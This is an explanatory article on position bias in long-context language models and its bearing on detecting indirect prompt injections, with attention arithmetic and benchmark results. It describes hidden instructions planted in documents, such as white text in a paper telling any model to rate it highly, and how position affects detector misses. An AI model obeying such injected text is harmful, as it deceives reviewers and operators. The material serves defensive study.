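# Position Effects in Long Contexts and the Detection of Injected Instructions

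## What are attention, a context window and an injected instruction?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from everything before it. Companies use these models to summarise email threads, screen job applications, check program code and assist with peer review. These tasks involve long documents whose authors the operator may not know. Models use some parts of a long input better than others, and a document can contain text that its author wrote to steer the model, a practice security researchers call prompt injection. Defenders have to deal with both problems at once, because the position of injected text in a long document may affect whether a model acts on it and whether a screening program finds it.

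### Tokens and the context window

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Unusual words take more tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens, three of them for "tiktoken". Different models split text differently, so the same document can have different lengths in tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words for one of the company's models and about 555,000 for another.

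The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives sizes of up to one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. A scientific paper of 12,000 tokens would fill about one per cent of a window that size.

What happens at the context window's limit depends on the software around the model. Recent Claude models stop generating when they reach the limit, while older ones returned an error before generating anything. Chat interfaces can drop the oldest turns first. For long conversations, Anthropic recommends compaction, which replaces the earlier parts with a summary. The company also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, so a model may not use a text well even if it fits in the window.

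The user of an application types only a small part of what the model receives. Before each call, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system instructions), descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the user's new request, any documents fetched by a search and the results of earlier tool calls into a single sequence. The tool descriptions also use tokens, according to OpenAI's *Counting tokens*. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the response as $Y = g(I_t \oplus C_t)$, where $g$ is the model, $I_t$ is the instruction, $C_t$ is the material it applies to, and $\oplus$ means joining two strings end to end. Special tokens usually mark the boundaries between parts, but in the standard design they pass through the same arithmetic as everything else. If a model gives the developer's words precedence over the words of a document,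 it learned to do so in training.

### Attention in numbers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer consists of layers, and each layer holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. Attention is the step in which a layer combines information from different tokens. From every token's vector the layer computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to average the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this reads

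$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key and $M$ is a mask, explained below. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total.

Suppose three tokens have keys of length 4, namely (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the third token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding up the products gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives the third token's attention weights, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are the numbers 10, 20 and 30, the third token's output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 30, or 14.25.

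Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. Without this step, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The unevenness would grow with longer keys, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that it leaves almost no gradient (the signal used to adjust the network during training).

Because the weights add up to 1, more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 to the example lowers the first token's weight from 0.665 to 0.007, although its score hasn't changed. A large weight also doesn't guarantee influence, because the layer multiplies each weight by the token's value. If the first token's value had been 0 instead of 10, its weight of 0.665 would have added nothing to the output. Some tokens, often the first in the input, receive large weights whatever their content, and researchers call them attention sinks.

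Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own weights. The part of the 2017 model that generated text had eight heads in each of six layers, so one input produced 48 separate sets of self-attention weights. Any single figure for the attention a passage receives is therefore an average over such sets or a selection from them.

### The causal mask and the encoding of position

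A model that learns by predicting the next token must not have access to that token while it learns. The causal mask $M$ takes care of this. It adds 0 to the scores of a token itself and of those before it, and −∞ to the scores of all later tokens. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, later tokens get no weight at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the resulting matrix as lower triangular. For the three tokens above, with scores of 0 and 1 assumed for the second row, it looks like this:

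| Token being computed | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

In an application, the causal mask makes the order of the parts determine which tokens can attend to which. Tokens in the system instructions at the front cannot attend to a document that follows them. The document's tokens can attend to the instructions, and the answer's tokens, which come last, can attend to everything before them. Encoder models, which typically classify text rather than continue it, have no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides.

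Apart from the mask, the formula does not depend on order, so shuffling the earlier tokens just moves their weights with them. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding, a vector of sines and cosines that differs at each position, with wavelengths from $2\pi$ to $10{,}000 \cdot 2\pi$ tokens. They also tested learned position vectors, which gave nearly the same results, but kept the sines and cosines because these might work on texts longer than any in training.

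Many later models use rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021). It rotates each query and key instead of adding a vector. It takes their entries in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the layer compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, only the difference between the two rotations affects the score. For a single pair of entries, *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the score as $\operatorname{Re}[(x_m W_q)(x_n W_k)^{*} e^{i(m-n)\theta}]$, in which position enters only through the distance $m-n$. The same query and key thus produce the same score at positions 10 and 4 as at positions 9,010 and 9,004. The angle $\theta$ differs from pair to pair, so different dimensions respond to distance on different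 scales, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows. Su and colleagues also report that the link between tokens weakens as the distance grows, which is one reason to expect a model to favour nearby text.

### Indirect prompt injection

In the first prompt injections, the attacker was the user, who typed words meant to override the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described how an attacker can inject an instruction without using the application, by putting it in material that the model is likely to retrieve for someone else's request, such as a web page or an email. They named this indirect prompt injection and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Generative AI Models*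 (2024), adds that an indirect injection may make the model disregard the user's request as well as the developer's instructions.

Peer review offers a mild example. A reviewer gives an assistant a 12,000-token paper and asks for a list of strengths and weaknesses and a rating. The paper's author has added a sentence, in white type on the white page, that instructs any model to rate the paper highly. The reviewer sees only blank space, but the software that extracts plain text for the model discards colour and type size, so the model receives the sentence as ordinary text. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for injected instructions in long documents, cites news reports of real manuscripts with such text in white or in a tiny font. Greshake and colleagues found that text invisible to the user also affected Bing Chat when it read a web page in Microsoft's browser.

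*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes the prompt from the data by origin. The prompt comes from the system's designer and is trusted, while the data comes from outside and is not. An injected instruction is one that an attacker has put into the data, even if it is plainly visible.

Two programs may read the paper in this example. The acting model writes the review and might obey the injected sentence. The detector only checks the text for injected instructions. Some detectors are small classifiers, some are language models prompted to look for injections, and some are procedures that inspect attention weights. The two programs can differ in design. Two of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested build on DeBERTa and DistilBERT, encoder models without a causal mask, whereas acting models such as Llama have one. Their inputs can also differ. A detector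 may get the paper alone, while the acting model gets it after the system instructions and perhaps before the user's request. The paper's first sentence is then at the start of the detector's input but somewhere in the middle of the acting model's.

### Attack success and detection errors

The attack success rate is the share of contaminated inputs (inputs that contain an injected instruction) on which the acting model performs the instructed action. It needs a baseline because the model may do the same thing without the instruction. In Liu and colleagues' code-review task, where the attacker wants a code change approved, GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the changes when no injected instruction was present and 30% under the simplest attack they tried. With 100 cases per task, the margin of error can reach almost ten percentage points, so this difference is not evidence that the attack worked.

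A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of contaminated inputs that it misses. Both rates are needed to judge a detector. In the same benchmark, the detector based on DeBERTa had a false positive rate of 0 in all four tasks, but its false negative rate was 100% because it flagged nothing, while the one based on DistilBERT flagged everything.

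The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common injected instructions are. On synthetic scientific papers, Meta's classifier Prompt Guard had a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 62%. If a conference received 10,000 papers and 100 of them contained injected instructions, a classifier with those rates would flag 38 of the 100 and 396 of the 9,900 clean papers. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

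### Three meanings of "boundary"

Discussions of position often speak of content "near a boundary", and the word has three meanings that have little to do with each other.

The first meaning is the start or end of a text, but the end of a document is the end of the model's input only if the application adds nothing after it.

"Boundary" can also mean the limit of the context window, which is a property of the model. In a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the last sentence of the 12,000-token paper is at the end of the text but more than a million tokens from the limit.

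Finally, a detector divides a text too long to read at once into segments, with cuts between them. A detector that reads 500 tokens at a time would divide the same paper into 24 segments, with 23 evenly spaced cuts, most of them far from either end. Liu and colleagues test a version of this in which the detector judges each segment separately and flags the whole input if it flags any segment. The acting model reads the text in one piece, without these cuts.

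### Attention and evasion

Models often use content at both ends of a long input better than content in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". If the ends of a text get more attention, we would expect an injected instruction there to be easier to detect, so it would be puzzling if it were harder. The puzzle comes partly from the word "attention", which may refer to the acting model, while a separate program with its own architecture and its own segments does the detecting. Explaining why detection would be harder at the ends still requires measurements of both programs.

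An injected instruction evades a defence only if the detector misses it and it influences the acting model on the same input. The average rates of these two events do not determine how often both occur together. With an attack success rate $a$ and a false negative rate $f$, the share of contaminated inputs on which both occur can lie anywhere between $\max(0,\, a+f-1)$ and $\min(a, f)$. If both rates are 50%, the share can range from zero, when the detector misses only instructions that the acting model ignores, to 50%, when it misses only those that the model follows. The two bounds are equal when either rate is 0% or 100%. Liu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 100% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their synthetic papers, so the 62% of injected instructions that Prompt Guard missed were all successful evasions.

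A change of position can move the two rates in the same direction or in opposite directions, and length complicates the comparison. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why defences weaken in long documents. The first is dilution, in which a short passage's signal weakens as more harmless text surrounds it. The second is that the positions of the injected and trusted instructions change their relative influence. The experiments show that adding harmless text has an effect, but they do not separate these two causes.

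## Do models use every part of a long text equally well?

Researchers test for position bias by placing the fact needed to answer a question at different points in a long text and counting how often a model answers correctly. Most of these tests use ordinary facts, so they show which parts of a text a model tends to overlook, but not directly whether it would obey an injected instruction. The results vary a good deal, partly because some researchers used inputs of 3,000 tokens and others used 100,000.

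### The U-shaped curve

The name "lost in the middle" comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one behind LongPIBench. Its main task imitates an assistant that answers from search results. The researchers gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. One passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that a search program ranked most relevant among those without the answer, so they looked plausible. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted an output as correct if it contained the right answer.

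With 20 passages, or about 2,900 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo, accuracy in per cent depended on the place of the answer passage as follows:

| Place | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B (16K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

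GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a lopsided U when plotted against the position of the answer passage. Accuracy fell 22 points between the first position and the tenth, then rose 9 points by the last. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth position. Given only the answer passage, it answered 88.3% correctly.

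The other models' curves are less pronounced. Claude-1.3's accuracy differed by about four points between its best and worst positions, and LongChat's fell after the start and barely recovered. Liu and colleagues tested whether models had learned to expect the best search results at the top. They shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, but the U-shaped curve remained. It also remained when they replaced the plausible passages with random ones, although accuracy rose.

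Their second task uses no meaningful text. The model receives a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs of random identifiers and has to return the value for a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst in the middle of the list. With 300 pairs, the 16K-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position, but it answered every item correctly once the researchers put the key before the list as well as after it. The model could evidently find a pair in the middle if it had the key while it processed the list. But the same change did little for the question-answering task.

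### How full the context window is

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that earlier results conflicted because researchers had filled different fractions of their models' windows. They therefore measured length relative to the window:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}.$$

An input of 4,000 tokens has a relative length of 0.5 in an 8,000-token window and about 0.03 in one of 128,000.

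The tests covered six open models. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B have context windows of 8K tokens, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B have 32K, and Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have 128K. There were four datasets of 100 items each. One compares people by age or speed, one places people in rooms, one requires the model to apply a logical rule, and one tracks the contents of boxes. Each item has a retrieval question, about something the text states outright, and a reasoning question, which requires combining statements. For example, if a text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the retrieval question might ask whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question whether Samantha is younger than Julian. All answers are yes or no (or true or false), so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

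Veseli and colleagues put the relevant text first, in the middle or last, and added irrelevant text until the input filled 6, 12, 25, 38, 50, 75 or 100% of the window. From the accuracy at the three positions they computed three measures:

$$\text{primacy} = \text{acc}_{\text{first}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}}, \qquad \text{recency} = \text{acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}},$$

$$\text{lost-in-the-middle intensity} = \begin{cases} \text{primacy} + \text{recency} & \text{if both are positive,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

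If a model scores 0.90 at the start, 0.70 in the middle and 0.85 at the end, its primacy is 0.20, its recency is 0.15 and its intensity is 0.35. If the score at the start drops to 0.68 and the others stay the same, its primacy becomes −0.02, its recency stays at 0.15 and its intensity becomes 0.

The intensity needs careful interpretation. With a score of 0.71 at the start it would be 0.16, and with 0.70 it would be 0, so a single item out of 100 can cause that change. It also can't be negative, so its average over many comparisons would be above zero even if position made no difference, because the middle would still score lowest by chance in about a third of them. Testing only three positions can also miss a dip that lies elsewhere. In the table above, LongChat's intensity is 0 if the tenth passage counts as the middle, because its accuracy there was slightly higher than at the end. But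 its accuracy at the fifteenth passage was lower than at either end. Primacy and recency, taken separately, are more informative than the intensity.

Veseli and colleagues found the familiar pattern of higher accuracy at both ends than in the middle when the input filled up to about half of the window. Averaged over models and datasets, this pattern was strongest when the input filled about 25% of the window for reasoning questions and about 38% for retrieval questions. Beyond half, the advantage of the start faded quickly, and on retrieval questions accuracy at the start fell below accuracy in the middle, while accuracy at the end held up. In a nearly full window, accuracy therefore depended mostly on how close the relevant text was to the end. For example, when Llama-3-70B answered reasoning questions with its window full, it did best with the relevant text at the end and worst with it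 at the start. The steady accuracy at the end rules out the possibility that the dip in the middle vanished because the models were guessing at every position.

When the input fills the context window, the end of the text is also the window's limit. The end still had an advantage when the input filled only a quarter of the window, so the advantage seems to come from being near the end of the text, where the answer begins, rather than near the window's limit.

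The researchers repeated the test with a more natural task, finding an obscure fact in one of several Wikipedia pages, and accuracy followed similar trends. When a model had answered the retrieval question correctly, it got the matching reasoning question right in 72 to 82% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 35 to 52% when it had not. Position also affected reasoning much less after a successful retrieval. This is a correlation, and some correct retrieval answers must have been lucky guesses, but it suggests that the models mostly failed to find the text in the middle and could reason well enough once they had found it.

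#### Is it really the fraction that matters?

The best evidence that the shift depends on relative length is that it came at a similar fraction of windows of very different sizes. Half the window is about 4,000 tokens at 8K and about 64,000 at 128K.

The figures from 2023 fit this pattern less well. Liu and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with windows of 4K and 16K tokens. Their 20-passage inputs filled about 72% of the smaller window and 18% of the larger, so the smaller version should have lost some of its preference for the start. Yet the two versions' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points at any of the five positions, and both had a primacy of about 22 points. The same happened with the 8K and 100K versions of Claude-1.3, although 30 passages filled more than half of the smaller window and about 4% of the larger. Perhaps each pair was the same network sold with two limits.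 If so, the advertised window is a poor guide to position effects, and the lengths on which a network was trained may matter more. The 2023 results for Flan-UL2 are consistent with this. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position while inputs stayed within its training length of 2,048 tokens, and the dip appeared in longer inputs.

The turning point at half the window is therefore a finding about six open models, and I would not treat it as a constant.

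The 12,000-token paper from the peer-review example fills a little over a third of a 32K window, which would put it about where the dip is strongest. In a million-token window, the same paper would fill a much smaller fraction than any that Veseli and colleagues tested.

### Studies that found little or no dip

Tests with very long inputs often show no U-shaped curve. Veseli and colleagues cite ∞Bench, a benchmark with inputs of around 100,000 tokens, which could not confirm the dip in the middle. Inputs of that length nearly fill a 128K window, so the result fits Veseli's account. *HELMET* (2024), another benchmark for long inputs, placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. Some, including Llama-3, still tended to favour the start, but in long inputs a fact in the middle was often easier to recall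 than one at the beginning. For a defender, the weak region of a very long input may therefore be its opening pages.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) used short prompts of five or ten passages and questioned whether the effect matters when a real search program chooses the passages. Accuracy followed a shallow U in a controlled test with one relevant passage and four that were easy to ignore. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, 79.2% when it came third and 82.7% when it came last.

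They then did the same with misleading passages. To measure how misleading a passage was, they gave it to a model with a question the passage did not answer, told the model to abstain in such cases, and recorded the probability that the model answered anyway. If that probability was above 80%, the passage counted as a hard distractor. When they moved a hard distractor among harmless passages, its effect was 36 to 44% at the beginning or end and 28 to 34% in the middle, so misleading passages had more effect in the same positions as helpful ones.

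Search programs tend to return relevant and misleading passages together. For more than 60% of the questions, the stronger programs' top ten results included at least one hard distractor. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five results in several ways, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model uses best, and none did significantly better than a random order. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged only from 74.3 to 75.5%. Their explanation is that a good position boosts the relevant passage and the misleading one about equally often, so the gains and losses cancel.

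The order of search results hardly affects average accuracy, because the effects of position cancel out across many questions. Position can still matter for a single hostile passage. In the controlled test, a misleading passage had more influence when it was at the beginning or end.

Some questions require several pieces of text, so a single position can't describe where the needed information is. In *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) gave three older models questions that required two to four documents out of 20. Accuracy was generally higher when the needed documents were next to each other than when other documents separated them. Two documents can occupy 190 pairs of positions among 20, so the researchers could test only a small selection.

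### Differences between models and languages

The shape of the curve depends on the model as well as on the length and the task, as Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. Even models of one family can differ. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2, the 7-billion-parameter model favoured only the end, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models favoured both the start and the end. Baker and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 that other developers had trained further for long inputs, and report a strong preference for the start with little or none for the end. The tasks differed, but the further training may well have changed the preference.

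In *Beyond Early-Token Bias*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) compared position bias across five languages with different word forms and sentence structures, using 2,000 question-answer pairs in each. They found that the bias depended mainly on the model and varied only slightly between languages. Qwen favoured late positions, contrary to earlier claims that language models generally favour early ones. Telling the model about positions in the prompt did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy. A defender who wants to know which part of a document a model neglects therefore has to test that model.

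### Recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test with newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. They report the gap between a model's best and worst positions, in percentage points:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
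| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but a gap of 2.1 points is much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points. The 2.1-point gap is about ten questions out of 500, and chance may account for much of it, since the best of five results would almost always be somewhat higher than the worst even if position had no effect.

Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues filled the input with randomly chosen documents, whereas the 2023 test used passages picked for their relevance to the question. They also kept the number of documents fixed, so they could not test whether the gap would grow in longer inputs. Accuracy became more even across positions when they switched on the "thinking" mode of two DeepSeek models, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They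 conclude that such models are nearly immune to position bias.

A harder test casts doubt on that conclusion. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, length and surrounding text separately. They hid a school mathematics problem in inputs of 8K, 32K or 64K tokens, either in the middle or at the very end, and surrounded it with one of three kinds of filler: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models with 50 problems per condition. With worked solutions as filler, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed accuracy by the following number of points:

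| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

Reversing the sign of these figures gives what Veseli and colleagues call recency. Recency grew steeply with length for the two MiMo models, while position hardly affected the other three. With 50 problems, the margin of error for a single accuracy can reach 14 points, so only the largest changes in this table, the two MiMo results at 64K, are reliable.

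The loss in the middle depended on the kind of filler. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models in the table (all except MiMo-v2-Flash) lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, and three of them had thinking switched on. The loss did not always grow with length, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8K and only 18 at 64K. For the five older models, Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated prose made almost no difference at 8K, but one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, lost 30 points at 64K.

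The older models often seem to have solved the wrong problem. Among their errors on problems in the middle, 76% matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% of their errors at the end. When the researchers left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end, all nine models came within four points of their normal accuracy at 8K, so they were able to solve it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may partly measure confusion between similar questions. That confusion is relevant to injected instructions because a hidden problem is a request to do something, and its position affected which of several requests the model carried out.

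Of these two studies of recent models, only the one by Zhang and colleagues separates the effect of position from that of length, and it includes no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also never places the problem at the start of the input, so it cannot distinguish a dip in the middle from a steady decline with distance from the end. Its longest inputs fill about half of a 128K window, the point where Veseli and colleagues saw the advantage for information at the start begin to fade.

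## Why do models favour some positions?

A transformer's design favours some positions regardless of the text's content. The causal mask gives early tokens extra influence, while residual connections and many positional encodings favour late ones. Training determines how strong each tendency becomes and can add other positional biases.

### The causal mask

The causal mask stops a token from attending to later tokens, but within a single layer it does not have to favour any position. For example, the last of four tokens can give each of the four a weight of 0.25. The imbalance comes from stacking layers, because in the second layer a token attends to vectors that already contain a mixture of earlier tokens.

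Suppose every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, token 1's vector contains only token 1, token 2's is half token 1 and half token 2, token 3's is a third of each of the first three, and token 4's is a quarter of each of the four. In the second layer, token 4 takes a quarter of each of these vectors, so its total weights are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{token 1:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.521\\
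\text{token 2:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.271\\
\text{token 3:}\quad & \tfrac14\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=0.146\\
\text{token 4:}\quad & \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=0.063
\end{aligned}$$

Token 1's content is in all four vectors and so reaches the output by four paths. Token 4's content has only one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, turned this into a general result. They treat the mask as a network of arrows between tokens and follow every path through the layers. Through $T$ layers, token $j$ can reach token $i$ by

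$$\binom{T-1+i-j}{i-j}$$

paths. With 32 layers, the first of our four tokens has 5,984 paths to the last position, and the last token still has one. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the total weight on the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. In the four-token example it would reach 0.997 after ten layers.

The proof depends on the softmax function, which never gives a weight of exactly 0 to a token that the mask allows, so every path through allowed tokens keeps some weight. Letting each token attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. If every token can attend to a whole block at the start, the weight collects on that block rather than on the first token alone.

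Wu and colleagues tested their theory on very small networks made of single-head attention layers with a classifier on top. Each input held eight labelled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the matching item. In the tests, identical items appeared at two positions, and the researchers switched which copy had the correct label. Although the answers had been spread evenly over all positions in training, the networks did better when the earlier copy had the correct label, and adding layers increased the difference.

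Large language models have dozens of layers and do not collapse onto the first token. Something in them must preserve the later ones.

### Residual connections

The calculation so far leaves out residual connections. In a real transformer, a layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so each token's own content also has a direct route upwards. To follow the weights through such a layer, researchers describe it as a mixture,

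$$R = (1-\lambda)I + \lambda A,$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights, $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was, and $\lambda$ is the share that comes from attention.

If half the signal bypasses attention at each layer, $\lambda$ is ½ and two layers give $R^2 = \tfrac14(I + 2A + A^2)$. Token 4's weight on itself is ¼(1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.391. Its weight on token 1 is ¼(2 × 0.25 + 0.521), or 0.255, and its weights on tokens 2 and 3 are 0.193 and 0.161. The weights are U-shaped across positions 1 to 4, even though the example involves no meaningful text and no training.

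However, the example overstates how much of the text gets extra weight. With 1,000 tokens and the same two layers, the last token has a weight of 0.251, the one before it 0.0005 and the first 0.0024. The rise at the end of the U-shaped curve covers only one token, so residual connections with equal attention can't explain why models use a whole passage well when it comes at the end.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, use the same mixture but let $\lambda$ differ from layer to layer. For a network with a finite number of layers they prove three statements about the total weight on the first $k$ tokens, whatever $k$ is:

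- Adding layers with a causal mask never lowers it.
- Reducing the share that comes from attention never raises it.
- Adding a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens never raises it.

The proofs assume that a later token never gives the first $k$ tokens a larger share of its attention than an earlier token does. A single attention head can easily violate this assumption, for example by attending to a particular word near the start. The assumption is more reasonable for attention weights averaged over heads and many texts. The researchers found violations in about 0.42% of comparisons using such averages from models with rotary encoding, and nearly all were tiny.

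These opposing forces do not always produce a U shape. In a version of the model that treats the layers as a continuous flow, Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case that satisfies their assumption but gives the middle token about 84% of the weight. Whether a model has a U shape depends on its attention weights and on how much each layer mixes.

#### Does the weight still collapse?

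Keeping half of the signal delays the collapse onto the first token but does not prevent it. The outcome depends on the sum of the attention shares over all layers. If that sum grows without limit as layers are added, the first token ends up with all the weight. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some. The four-token example shows both cases:

| Share from attention | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
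|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ½ in every layer | 2 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| ½ in every layer | 10 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| ½, then half as much in each further layer | Unlimited | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.149 | 0.418 |

In the last row the shares add up to 1, and the U survives any number of layers.

This theorem requires limits on the size of the query, key and value matrices and on the positional encoding. It also concerns infinitely deep networks, so we can't use it to determine which case a 36-layer model belongs to. But it does show that depth need not cause a collapse if attention changes the vectors little enough.

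To apply the theory to real models, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each layer from the lengths of the vectors before and after attention. For example, $\lambda$ is about 0.05 if attention adds a vector one tenth as long as the existing one and at right angles to it. They then predicted how much each token in a 256-token text influences the next word and compared the prediction with influence measured from gradients. They tested ten pretrained models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text each.

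They expressed the error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that weight would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed $\lambda$ of ½, and 0.09 with the measured shares. For the five models with ALiBi, a positional encoding described below, the attention weights in the prediction came only from the mask and the encoding, not from the words.

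The advantage varied more between models in texts of 2,048 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error was 0.05 with measured shares and 0.55 with the fixed share, but for BLOOM-7B1 the errors were 0.14 and 0.15. In a stronger test, the researchers multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether the first and last 26 tokens would gain or lose influence in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

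These tests measure how tokens influence the model's prediction of the next word. A token can affect that prediction without helping the model answer a question, and the researchers leave the link between influence and accuracy for future work.

### Distance decay

Some positional encodings reduce attention to distant tokens, which can widen the right arm of the U. The simplest is ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts $m \times (i-j)$ from the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$. After the softmax, a token's weight is multiplied by $e^{-m}$ for each step of distance.

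Decay and the causal mask pull in opposite directions when layers accumulate. Distant tokens lose weight within each layer but have more paths through the network. Wu and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, a token at distance $x$ has a total weight of

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

where $t$ is the number of layers minus one. This expression is largest near $x^{*} = t/(e^m-1)$. With 32 layers, the peak would lie about 295 tokens back for $m = 0.1$ and about 3,085 tokens back for $m = 0.01$.

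The formula describes a hump, with less weight on both sides of the peak, so the mask and the decay do not make a U by themselves. The four tokens show what residual connections change. Let $m$ be 0.69, so that each step of distance halves the weight:

| Share from attention | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.185 | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.284 |
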